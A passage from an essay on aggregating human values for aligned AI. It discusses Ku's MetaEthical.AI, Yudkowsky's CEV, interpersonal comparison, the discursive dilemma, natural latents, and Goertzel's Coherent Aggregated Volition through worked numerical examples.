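June Ku makes this a separate step in MetaEthical.AI. Ku's procedure attributes concepts and preferences to each brain and works out what the person would value after better reasoning, but the result is still in the brain's own terms. Before comparing people's utility functions, Ku would therefore "cash them out extensionally in terms of their referents in the world", in the words of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's introduction to the code, describes these referents as events in the world. In symbols, the translated function for person j is

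U_j(w) = u_j(m_j(w)).

Here m_j(w) describes outcome w in person j's terms, and u_j is the value j puts on whatever fits that description. Ana's m describes how much people interfere with one another in w, and Ben's describes which options people really have. Ana's u and Ben's u apply to different qualities, but their translated functions apply to the same outcomes, so the AI can compare the two functions.

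The AI has to work out what each person's values refer to in every outcome it could bring about, as well as in the world as it is. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku gives the examples "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which may pick out the same animals although they differ in meaning. Someone who wants to protect creatures with hearts and someone who wants to protect creatures with kidneys would then agree about every animal alive today, but they would disagree about a plan to breed animals that have hearts but no kidneys.

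In the running example, translation replaces each person's statement with their row of scores in the original table. The totals for w1 to w4 are 16, 24, 16 and 28, so w4 wins. The word "freedom" no longer appears, so nobody has to decide what it means. Dan's statement contradicted the other three, but he makes the same choice as Ben between any of these outcomes. If w4 were impossible, w2 would win because both of them want it, whereas counting their statements would have put Dan alone against a majority.

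### Comparing one person's points with another's

These totals rely on the common scale that the example assumed. Translation doesn't supply that scale, because the AI can know which outcomes Ana calls free without knowing how her gains compare with Chen's. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) contrasts two common assumptions, that well-being can be compared precisely between people and that it can't be compared at all. Under the second, the AI can reject an outcome only if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. It couldn't reject any of the four outcomes that way, so it would have no reason to prefer w4 to w1.

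Pivato develops a compromise based on approximate comparisons between people, and shows that very weak assumptions can narrow the choice to a fairly small set. Rough comparisons are enough here. Moving from w2 to w4 takes 3 points each from Ben and Dan and gives 5 each to Ana and Chen, so w4 beats w2 unless Ben's and Dan's points count more than 5/3 as much as Ana's and Chen's. w1 could beat w4 only if Ana's points counted more than five times as much as everyone else's. A builder who can compare people to within a factor of 1.6 can therefore safely choose w4.

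People's choices alone don't provide even a rough scale for how strongly they feel. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that any method of estimating average reward from comparisons can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with only two raters, two options and unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues mention other evidence that could help, such as how long people take to choose, which can indicate strength of feeling. Response times would be harder to interpret with value words, since someone may also hesitate because they aren't sure what "free" covers.

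### Splitting one outcome into two

Ku's prototype started from people's rankings, which don't need a common scale. Ku suggests thinking of its social welfare function as choosing a "center of gravity" between the translated functions. A commenter pointed out that the AI can't determine from a ranking of outcomes whether to prefer the middle outcome to a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of the worst. Ku agreed and planned to make the functions cover such gambles. The commenter also objected that the compromise depends on the ontology. If the AI represents two outcomes as one because everyone agrees they are the same, the relative distances between people's rankings change.

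Suppose one person ranks a above b and another ranks b above a, so they disagree about one pair. The AI then distinguishes two versions of b, b1 and b2, which both people rank equally. They now disagree about two pairs, a versus b1 and a versus b2, although neither has changed their mind.

This can affect the compromise when the AI has to trade off one dispute against another. Suppose Lena ranks a above b and c above d, while her two neighbours rank b above a and d above c. All three rank a and b above c and d. The combined ranking must settle both disputes and keep any ties that everyone shares. We can have the AI choose the ranking with the smallest total squared distance from the three individual rankings, just as a centre of gravity is the point with the smallest total squared distance from a set of points. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently.

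| What the compromise gives Lena | Total with the original outcomes | Total if the AI splits b | Total if the AI splits d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her way on a and b only | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Her way on c and d only | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Her way on neither | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Her way on both | 8 | 18 | 18 |

With the original outcomes, Lena wins the dispute over c and d if the AI splits b, and the dispute over a and b if it splits d. So whoever decides which distinctions the AI draws also decides which dispute she wins.

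Adding up scores avoids this problem. If the AI splits w2 into two versions that everyone values equally, each version totals 24 and w4 still wins with 28. But adding up scores requires a common scale, which Ku's rankings were a way to avoid.

Ku replied that the initial version assumes an ontology, perhaps from an oracle or from the AI's own model of the world. This only postpones the problem. The AI's model might distinguish millions of physical versions of b and only a few of d, and those numbers wouldn't reflect how much anyone cares about either. The AI could instead merge outcomes that everyone ranks equally. But then one bus enthusiast who cared about the serial numbers on the buses in b could force the AI to split b, which would affect a dispute between Lena and her neighbours that has nothing to do with buses.

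Procaccia and colleagues propose a fix for the same fault in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where adding a near-copy of one response can change the scores of the others. They give each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies then split roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. If b1 and b2 counted for half each, Lena's dispute over a and b would count as one pair again. Procaccia and colleagues proved that with these weights a near-copy has little effect on the scores. They also tested the weighted and standard methods on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters, and extra near-copies affected the standard method significantly more.

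Their proof assumes that people value similar responses similarly, so it needs a measure of similarity. Halpern and colleagues observe that the designer no longer has to find duplicates but has to specify when two responses count as close. People with different concepts may disagree about that too. Ana may see a large difference between having no permit system and having one in which officials grant every permit, while Ben sees hardly any.

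### When one person's concept has an equivalent in another's terms

The formula for U_j assumes that the AI can describe each shared outcome in every person's terms. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when someone can be sure that their own concept can be expressed in another person's terms. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X1 and X2. Each explains the connection between the parts by a hidden quantity, called a latent, but their latents may be quite different.

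Wentworth and Lorell call a latent L natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires L to account for everything that connects the two parts. Once you know L, learning X1 gives you no further help in predicting X2:

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) · P(X2 | L).

The other condition is redundancy, which requires that you can work out L from either part alone:

L = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

The temperature of a gas in a closed container roughly meets both conditions. You can measure it in any fair-sized portion of the gas, and once you know it, the motions of the molecules in that portion don't help you predict the motions in a distant portion.

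If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers. Each part contains the information about Alice's latent, and whatever the parts share has to go through Bob's latent, so his must contain that information too. Only natural latents guarantee this. Bob could use either part, X1 or X2, as his latent, so Alice can't be sure of a translation unless each part determines her latent by itself.

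The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 flips. The side that comes up more often in one batch nearly always comes up more often in the other. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias can work out the more frequent side with an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

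Value words probably fail the mediation condition. If the police everywhere search people on a whim, Ana could discover this in any town, but it wouldn't explain why two towns also share a language and a climate. Translation may still be possible, because the argument requires only that the concept being translated be redundant. Ben could express Ana's concept if Ana could discover it in any town and his own picture of the country explained everything the towns share. He would need that whole picture, not just his word "freedom". Even if he understood exactly what Ana means, he could still care about something else.

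The guarantee also requires that natural latents exist, that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts, and that they make the same predictions. People arguing about a law often make different predictions. The post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* identifies a weakness in the theory when the two sets of predictions are only approximately the same.

It can also be unclear whether a word stands for one latent or several. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* begins with the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. The post proves a theorem inspired by the question, but doesn't explain how the theorem might answer it. We could also ask what makes freedom from curfews the same thing as freedom from censorship. If they share only a name, the AI should translate Ana's "freedom" as two values and find out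 how much she cares about each.

Wentworth and Lorell think concepts largely converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the things a word could mean before they hear it. This is good evidence of convergence for words like "cup", but it is less clear that anybody learns "justice" this way.

### When a person's own categories change

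Translation can also be difficult within one person, who may learn that the world doesn't divide up as they thought. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for machines. Suppose an agent has a classical model of physics and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If its programmers give it a quantum model instead, atoms are no longer fundamental and may not appear in the model at all. The agent then can't determine which states would achieve its goal.

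De Blanc's solution has the same form as the formula for U_j. He maps the states of the new model to those of the old one, and gives each new state the value of the old state it corresponds to. If a new state could correspond to several old ones, it gets the probability-weighted average of their values. He chooses this map together with one in the opposite direction, so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible. With a good pair of maps, you can translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there, translate that result back, and end up close to the original model's prediction. The two models should also agree on what the agent will observe.

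He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten attempts matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and gave the new middle square about a 50% chance of being either of the two old inner squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as we would expect. If its goal had been the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new second square a value of 1 and the new middle square a value of about 0.5.

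De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also relies on how well the models predict each other, which may not be enough to determine what a person cares about. Suppose a woman values "heat" in her mouth and doesn't know that the burn of a chilli isn't caused by high temperature. Once she learns the difference, she might value high temperature, spiciness, both or neither.

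De Blanc's approach would divide the value of "heat" between the two according to how closely each resembles her old category. She might prefer to ask which one she would have valued if she had always known the difference. Or she might taste both again and find that she had only ever wanted the chilli. Her choice among these methods also reflects her values, so the AI shouldn't make it for her. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their ontology changes, because this may help us build agents that serve human values.

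A word can also turn out to refer to nothing. The theologian in Luke Muehlhauser's imagined exchange defines "ought" as what a just and loving God approves of. If there is no God, no outcome has God's approval, so all outcomes score the same under the theologian's definition. He then has no influence on the target, although he surely cares which outcome happens.

Ku discusses a similar problem with consciousness. Some philosophers conclude from the success of physical explanations that consciousness doesn't exist, but Ku objects that they then can't make sense of the view that conscious suffering is bad. Ku prefers to say that consciousness exists but is a physical process, perhaps different from what we first thought, so values about consciousness still refer to something. The AI could treat the theologian the same way, by translating God's approval as the approval of an ideally just and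 loving person. He might reject this translation as missing the point, so the AI would have to find out whether he accepts it.

### Interpreting before or after extrapolating

The AI could first work out what a person's words mean now, then extrapolate what the person would want under those meanings. Or it could extrapolate first, then interpret the wiser person who results. Ku takes the second approach, having the AI translate the values of each person's rational self rather than their present values.

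The order matters for the woman who values "heat", a concept that doesn't distinguish temperature from spiciness. If the AI interprets her values before extrapolating them, it must decide for her how to divide the concept. If it extrapolates first, she learns the difference and can make that decision herself.

The order also matters for Emil, who uses "cruel" only for physical pain. If the AI fixes that meaning at the start, his principle against cruelty will not cover mockery, even if he learns how much it hurts children. If the AI extrapolates first, he can consider whether pain is what matters about cruelty, and he may decide that his old concept left out something important.

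But if the AI extrapolates first, Emil's concept of cruelty could change in ways he would reject today. His later self might still say "Never be cruel to a child" but count any refusal to buy a child sweets as cruel. An AI that interpreted only his later self would attribute to Emil a value he has never held, and no one could tell this from the wording of his principle.

In practice, the AI can't extrapolate Emil without interpreting him along the way. To predict how he would respond to an argument about cruelty, it has to know what he means by "cruelty" when he hears the argument. One commenter on Ku's talk suggested that the AI work out people's values and fit them into its model of the world at the same time. A simpler approach would be to interpret Emil, extrapolate him a little, interpret him again, and record every change in his concepts. The builder could then ask him which changes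 he accepts.

### How far to trust a distant self

CEV includes a measure that could help with this, which Yudkowsky calls "distance". It covers how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to their present self, and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. At a short distance, Emil would readily agree with his extrapolated volition once someone explained it to him. At a medium distance, it would become obvious to him in hindsight, but only after long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

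Yudkowsky gives an extrapolated wish less weight as the distance grows, and he discounts "do this" much faster than "don't do that". He imagines an 80% chance that our very distant selves would place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI shouldn't then encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. Likewise, if a distant Emil were horrified by mockery, the AI could advise teachers against it before the present Emil understood why. To recommend a new form of discipline on his behalf, it would need a much shorter distance.

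But distance wouldn't reliably detect a change of meaning. A good explanation might persuade Emil to accept a new sense of "cruel" without making him aware of what the old one covered. Yudkowsky called the measure ad hoc and expected to replace it. Later in the same essay, he concluded that his rules about how much influence extrapolated wishes should have may not belong in the AI's first procedure.

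### Growing up together

CEV also extrapolates people together. Yudkowsky includes the words "had grown up farther together" because he doesn't want the AI to work out who you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. People normally influence one another, and he hopes to include the social forces that make them nicer. The AI might leave out influences that people judge not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

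Growing up together could make people easier to interpret. If Ana, Ben and Chen talked long enough, they would probably discover they mean different things by "freedom" and might agree on three separate words. But people who talk a lot also pick up one another's usage, and a member of a small minority hears the majority's usage far more often than the majority hears theirs.

Suppose that after centuries of simulated conversation, Chen and Dan both adopt Ana's concept of freedom and her values. Each of them now gives w1 to w4 the scores 10, 2, 2 and 7. The totals become 32, 16, 8 and 28, so the target changes from w4 to w1. If Chen gave up collective self-rule because he found good arguments against it, extrapolation has worked as intended. But if he stopped thinking about it because hardly anyone around him had a word for it, the AI has lost something he cared about, even though the totals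 are the same.

Yudkowsky gives minorities some protection. He writes that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. But this rule applies to the wishes people have after extrapolation, so it can't protect a concept that they lost during extrapolation.

Yudkowsky's idea of "spread" could help earlier in the process. Spread describes cases where an extrapolated volition is unpredictable, for instance because it depends on chance. The AI could extrapolate Chen several times, once among everyone, once mostly among people who share his concept of self-rule, and once with little company. If he kept the concept in some extrapolations and lost it in others, the AI could treat the result as spread. In such cases, Yudkowsky wants CEV to leave options open and wait for people to decide. The extrapolations would need careful design, because small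 groups can also talk their members into things.

Ku's procedure extrapolates one brain at a time and combines the results afterwards. Ku points out that people who follow the same norm can still differ if the norm takes account of each person's current state. Chen could then refine his idea of self-rule while Ana refined her idea of non-interference, and the AI would translate both. Chen might still hear Ana's arguments in some of his simulated futures, but he would judge them by his own standards.

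## Whether combining people's values keeps each person's values coherent

Once the AI has translated each person's values into shared outcomes, an aggregation rule combines them. We can set three requirements for this step. *Coherent inputs* means that each person's values fit together before the AI combines them. *Coherent output* means that the combined values fit together. *Intact links* means that if someone wants one thing only if they also get another, the rule doesn't count them as wanting the first unconditionally.

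A rule for combining people's values can break a link between one person's preferences without producing a contradiction. In an invented example, Chen's town must decide whether to run its own police and whether to elect its council. Chen wants local police only if voters can remove the council that commands the police. His neighbours Nora and Omar have other views.

| | Local police, elected council | Local police, appointed council | National police, elected council | National police, appointed council |
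|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Nora | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Omar | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

Suppose they vote on the two questions separately, each with their favourite outcome in mind. Chen and Nora win the vote for local police, and Nora and Omar win the vote for an appointed council. The result is coherent, since it is what Nora wants. But it has the lowest total and is the worst outcome for Chen, whose vote helped bring it about because the ballot recorded his support for local police without his condition.

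### The discursive dilemma

Voting on questions separately can also produce a contradiction. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from legal scholarship on courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
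| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet a majority finds that there was a contract, a majority finds that it was breached, and a majority still rejects liability. The defendant therefore wins if the judges vote only on liability, but loses if they vote on the contract and the breach and let those results settle liability. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that discusses connected questions. The group must either follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent by overruling the majority on at least one.

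Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't help if the new rule resembles it in certain ways. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when the questions include two propositions and their conjunction:

- It works for every combination of coherent individual judgments.
- It counts everyone equally.
- It decides each proposition only by how people judged that proposition, and treats all propositions alike.
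- Its verdicts are complete (for every proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

The proof is short for three judges. Under these conditions, the court's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract and one accepts that there wasn't, and the court must side with one view or the other. It contradicts itself either way. If it accepts propositions with two supporters, it finds a contract and a breach but no liability. If it accepts those with one supporter and rejects those with two, it finds no contract and no breach but holds the defendant liable.

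List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting keeps a group's verdicts consistent if its members' views are suitably structured. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so its verdicts are as consistent as that person's. Political opinions sometimes line up like this, from left to right, but differences in meaning may not.

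### Three standards for "wrong"

Suppose Hanna, Dev and Rita agree on all the facts about every act. Hanna calls an act wrong exactly when it harms someone, Dev when it deceives someone, and Rita when it violates someone's rights. They judge four acts.

| Act | What all three agree it does | Hanna | Dev | Rita | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop undercuts a rival, which closes | Harms | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
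| A guest praises a dreadful meal | Deceives | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| A walker crosses a private field and leaves no trace | Breaches a right | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| A man tells his brother a cruel lie about their father | Harms and deceives | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |

By majority vote, an act is wrong only if it has at least two of the three features. But Hanna, Dev and Rita all hold that some single feature is enough to make an act wrong. The majority's verdicts therefore contradict a principle that all three accept, even though each person's views are consistent.

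Voting on principles instead of acts fails too. Only Hanna thinks harm is enough, only Dev thinks deception is, and only Rita thinks a breach of rights is. A majority rejects each claim, yet everyone agrees that one of them is true. This is an instance of List and Pettit's dilemma, which they point out arises with "or" as well as with "and".

Changing the number of votes required doesn't fix the problem either. If one vote makes an act wrong, each of the three features is enough on its own. If it takes three votes, only acts with all three features are wrong. Yet everyone agrees that only one feature decides whether an act is wrong. Among these simple rules, only one that always follows the same person can respect that agreement. The three people also can't be lined up in the way that would make majority voting work, because whoever stood in the middle would be alone in condemning one of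 the acts.

What a builder should do about this contradiction depends on what each person means by "wrong". If Hanna means "harmful", Dev means "deceptive" and Rita means "rights-breaching", they agree only in words that a single feature is enough to make something wrong. Replacing "wrong" with each person's meaning then removes the contradiction, because the principle becomes a different and rather trivial claim for each of them. None of them ever meant "having at least two of the features", which is the majority's sense of the word.

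If "wrong" has the same meaning for all three and they apply different standards, as the shared-role view holds, the contradiction is real. A builder who takes this view can't remove the contradiction by translating the word differently for each person, and has to choose a better way of combining their standards.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

A builder might at least expect to be safe in following people when they all agree. Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, argued that this depends on why they agree. Suppose Nora and Omar both support a new bypass. Nora wants less traffic in town and thinks there is a 90% chance that the bypass will reduce it. Omar owns a petrol station, wants more traffic, and thinks there is a 90% chance that it will bring more. Each would gain 10 if they turn out to be right and lose 10 if they turn out to be wrong, so each expects

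0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

Both people vote for the bypass, but only one of them can get what they want. If they agreed on the probability, whatever it was, one person's expected gain would equal the other's expected loss, so the bypass wouldn't be worth even a small cost. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity* and denied that a planner must defer to it.

List and Pettit describe a related case. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile if the danger is serious, the guard would work and everyone can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three vote against the guard, even though two out of three believe each condition holds. If the majority is right about every condition, the unanimous decision is a mistake.

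People who want opposite things can agree to the same sentence because they interpret it differently. Suppose Nora and Omar both say they want "a livelier high street". Nora means more people strolling, which requires less traffic, while Omar means more passing trade, which requires more traffic.

With better forecasts, they would no longer agree about the bypass, but they could agree on every forecast and still both endorse the livelier high street. Their agreement about the high street is also less useful, because the planner can't tell from it whether to build anything, whereas a vote for the bypass at least specifies what to build. So a builder should translate people's statements before treating unanimity as a reason to act, and then check whether people would still agree if they shared the same information.

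### Voting on what a word covers

The builder could instead give the value word one shared meaning and let people vote on what it should be. List (2006), in *Which worlds are possible?*, shows that this can fail even when there is only one word to settle. He imagines a group whose members each sort a set of worlds into possible and impossible ones, and notes that the result also covers sorting worlds by whether they are permissible or desirable. The result also applies to sorting outcomes by whether they are "free". At least one outcome must count as free and at least one must not, since otherwise the word wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

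Suppose there are three outcomes, and Ana calls only w1 free, Ben only w2 and Chen only w3. Nothing counts as free under majority vote, but everything does if one vote is enough. In general, with n people and k outcomes, a threshold of t votes guarantees that at least one outcome counts as free only if t < n/k + 1, and that at least one does not only if t > n(k − 1)/k. With three people and three outcomes, no threshold guarantees both, because t would have to be below 2 and above 2. List proves more generally that if there are at least three outcomes, and the group must adopt any classification that everyone shares and decide each outcome only by the votes on that outcome, then one fixed person's classification always prevails.

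He describes several ways out. In one, the group compares whole classifications instead of deciding each outcome separately, and chooses a permitted one that agrees with as many individual judgments as possible. For Ana, Ben and Chen, this produces a three-way tie between their own classifications, which each match five of the nine judgments. The other three permitted classifications, which each call two outcomes free, match only four. The group would therefore still need a way to break the tie.

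Definitions also connect value words to other words. Computer scientists meet a similar problem when they merge ontologies, which are sets of definitions and claims about particular things. Porello and Endriss (2014), in *Ontology merging as social choice*, treat each ontology as a ballot and show that a majority vote can contradict definitions that everyone shares. To put their abstract example in everyday terms, suppose three people agree that manipulation is influence that is both hidden and harmful, and that acceptable influence is never manipulation. They disagree about an advertisement. One thinks it is hidden and harmful, another that it is only hidden, and the third that it is only harmful, so the last two find it acceptable. A majority then supports each of the claims that the advertisement is hidden, harmful and acceptable, but under the shared definitions all three can't be true.

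When everyone shares the definitions, majority voting on the remaining claims is guaranteed to give a consistent result if and only if every possible contradiction can be reduced to at most two of those claims. If two claims each win a majority, at least one person accepts both, and because that person's views are consistent, the two claims can't contradict each other. Contradictions that involve more claims require a higher threshold. In the Anthropic exercise, a statement needed at least 72% agreement in both opinion groups. If everyone had voted on everything, at least 16% of people would have accepted any three winning statements, so no three could contradict one another, but four could.

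Even this safeguard assumes that the statements have a shared meaning. The person who accepts all three shows that they are consistent as that person understands them, but they could still conflict under the AI's interpretation. Porello and Endriss assume that everyone uses a common vocabulary, and leave matching up people's concepts to other methods.

Porello and Endriss also show that a vote can miss agreement that people express in different words. Suppose three people all accept that "free", "unhindered" and "at liberty" are equivalent, but each applies a different one of these terms to a certain law. Each person's view implies all three descriptions, but each description gets only one vote out of three, so a majority vote accepts none of them. They prove that if a rule treats all people and all statements alike, decides each statement separately, and always accepts what everyone's view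 implies, it must accept either everything that anybody says or every possible statement.

They suggest several simple procedures that do not decide each statement separately. One accepts statements in order of popularity and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. For Hanna, Dev and Rita, it would first accept the unanimous principle that a single feature is enough, then the majority's verdicts until one conflicted with the principle. The AI would never contradict itself, but because each majority verdict has two supporters, an arbitrary tie-break would decide which verdict to skip and therefore which feature counts as enough. Another procedure settles either the definitions or the claims about particular things first, so the builder can choose whether to protect what people mean by a word or how they apply it.

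### Adding up whole utility functions

A different remedy is to stop voting on statements and combine everything that each person cares about. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that gives this approach its main support. Suppose each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and so do the target's. Suppose also that the target is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody is. Then the target's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, apart from a constant:

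W = a_1·U_1 + a_2·U_2 + … + a_n·U_n.

If the target must also rank one gamble above another whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights must be positive. The theorem doesn't determine how large they should be, so the AI still needs a way to compare one person's points with another's.

A weighted sum always gives a coherent output because it assigns one number to each outcome. In Chen's town, it also preserves the link between his views on the police and the council. The total includes his 0 for local police under an appointed council, so the AI can't treat his conditional support for local police as support for that outcome. The arrangement he wanted gets the highest total. If Nora and Omar had cared much more, their preferences could have outweighed his, but the AI would still have interpreted his view correctly.

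The sum also avoids the trouble with "wrong". Suppose each person loses one point when someone commits an act that they call wrong. The cases of the shop, the guest and the walker each lower the total by one point, and the cruel lie lowers it by two. Each feature counts against an act by itself, so the AI has reason to avoid all four acts without having to declare which are "wrong". This works if Hanna, Dev and Rita are willing to trade one wrong against another. If Rita thinks that no amount of good can justify breaching a right, the sum misrepresents her, because other people's points can outweigh hers.

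Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Without that assumption, a target that must follow every unanimous preference would have to favor Nora and Omar's bypass. An AI that uses its own probabilities for everyone can reject the bypass, but it then overrules both of them. Under CEV, the justification would be that they would agree if they knew more.

June Ku's social welfare function also combines whole utility functions into what *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* calls their "center of gravity". The prototype turns people's rankings into a single ranking, so it can't rank a above b, b above c and c above a, as majority votes sometimes do. It avoids such cycles by letting the order of two outcomes depend on how people rank the others. For the same reason, the compromise can change when the AI divides outcomes differently. Halpern and colleagues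 explain that reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback follow the Borda count, so they do something similar, though nobody planned it.

### Coherence in CEV

In CEV, "coherence" means agreement between people. Yudkowsky defines it as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions, not countered by strong disagreement. It grows as more people agree and as they support their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It shrinks as more people disagree. He thinks countering coherence should be easier than creating it.

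"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" uses "muddle" for contradictions within a person's volition. For example, someone might not want a banana if they had one, but complain indignantly if they didn't. Muddle reduces how much a person's wish adds to coherence or their opposition subtracts from it. If there is too much muddle or unpredictability, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

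This protects against incoherence within one person's wishes better than against incoherence that comes from combining people's wishes. The three judges aren't muddled, and neither are Hanna, Dev and Rita. If the AI measured agreement separately for each wish, it could find enough agreement on several wishes that can't all come true, and it couldn't detect the conflict from each person's muddle score. It would also have to check whether the combined wishes are compatible. Yudkowsky doesn't describe such a check, but he wants the AI to be consistent when it reflects on itself, which might lead it to add one.

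He doubted that these rules belong in the AI's first procedure because, if every change required a compromise, people who wanted to abolish that requirement would have to compromise on how to do it. So he thought a side that won decisively enough might need the power to rewrite the procedure entirely. That would make the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it would remove a safeguard for people with unusual values.

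### Coherent Aggregated Volition

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) proposed an alternative that works with people's present goals. He groups each person's goals and beliefs into a set called a "gobs", because people usually define their goals in terms whose interpretation depends on their beliefs. A person's gobs can be inconsistent. The AI looks for a single gobs that scores well on logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to everyone's gobses, and evidence for its beliefs.

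These criteria can conflict, as the case of Hanna, Dev and Rita shows. Each of them judges the four acts and accepts the principle that one feature is enough, which makes five judgments each and fifteen in total. The table shows how many of the fifteen each combined view matches.

| Combined view | Hanna | Dev | Rita | Total | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's view on everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | No |
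| Hanna's standard | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Dev's standard | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Rita's standard | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| Breaching a right is wrong, and so is harming and deceiving together | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Yes |

The view most similar to everyone's is the inconsistent one. If the AI considers only consistent views, three tie. It could break the tie by favouring whichever view is not too far from anyone's own, which would select the mixed standard in the last row, although nobody holds it. It could instead favour compactness, which would probably select Hanna's or Dev's standard because each takes fewer words to state.

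Goertzel leaves such choices open, including how to average similarity, how to measure compactness and how to weigh the criteria. He considers this freedom an advantage, and expects that CEV would have just as many open choices if anyone specified it as precisely. That may be true, but whoever sets these parameters decides between Hanna and Dev, so the choice needs its own justification.

Goertzel's proposal also needs a way to measure how similar two gobses are. Comparing wording would make Ana and Ben seem similar, because both say that freedom matters, while comparing favoured outcomes would pair Ben with Dan. He suggests combining people's own measures of similarity, which he expects to differ less than their goals and beliefs do. This might help if people knew what others meant, but they tend to overestimate how many others share their sense of a word.

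### Making each person coherent first

Some defenders of CEV say extrapolation resolves each person's incoherence before the AI combines their values with anyone else's. The AI would point out Emil's contradictions to an idealized version of him and ask how he wants to resolve them. Only the differences between people would then remain.

Suppose Emil accepts three claims that can't all be true: cruelty to children is never acceptable, mocking a child is cruel, and teachers may sometimes mock a child. He can become consistent by giving up any one of them. If he gives up the first, he will accept some cruelty to children. If he gives up the second, he will change what he calls cruel but not his view of what teachers may do. If he gives up the third, he will oppose teachers ever mocking a child. Each option changes one claim, so an AI can't pick the right one by looking for the smallest change.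 It has to ask Emil, and his answer may depend on how it asks.

Goertzel describes experiments with a system for reasoning about probabilities. He started with an inconsistent set of beliefs and repaired it by replacing one belief at a time with one that fitted the others better. Sometimes the resulting set was very different from the original, even though a consistent set existed close to the original. He acknowledges that this isn't quite the same as extrapolating a person, and he gives no figures. But it illustrates the danger that a series of apparent improvements can lead away from what a person believed.

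He also doubts that an inconsistent person has a single extrapolation. Fred might develop into many different future Freds, and the AI would need some way to average them. Different averaging methods could lead it to different conclusions about whether Fred really wants to marry Susie. Yudkowsky himself has denied that extrapolating someone must give a single outcome, and wants the AI to leave options open when extrapolation gives several.

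Ku's procedure does choose, by applying a social welfare function to all the ways Emil's thinking could continue before applying one to different people. If some future Emils judge discipline by harm, some by deception and some by rights, the procedure has to combine their values as it would combine those of Hanna, Dev and Rita. The resulting ranking will be coherent, but it may not match the values of any future Emil or reflect the reasons that led each of them to change his mind.

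Even if extrapolation made each person's values coherent, combining them could still fail to preserve that coherence. The discursive dilemma arises even when the judges make no mistakes, and Chen loses his condition even though his preferences are coherent. Individual extrapolation can therefore supply coherent inputs at best, and the aggregation rule has to preserve their coherence.

| Remedy | Coherent inputs | Coherent output | Intact links |
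|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each statement | Assumes them | Not guaranteed | No |
| Vote on the premises, then draw the conclusion | Assumes them | Only if the premises can't conflict | No |
| Weighted sum of utility functions | Assumes them | Yes | Yes, though others can outweigh them |
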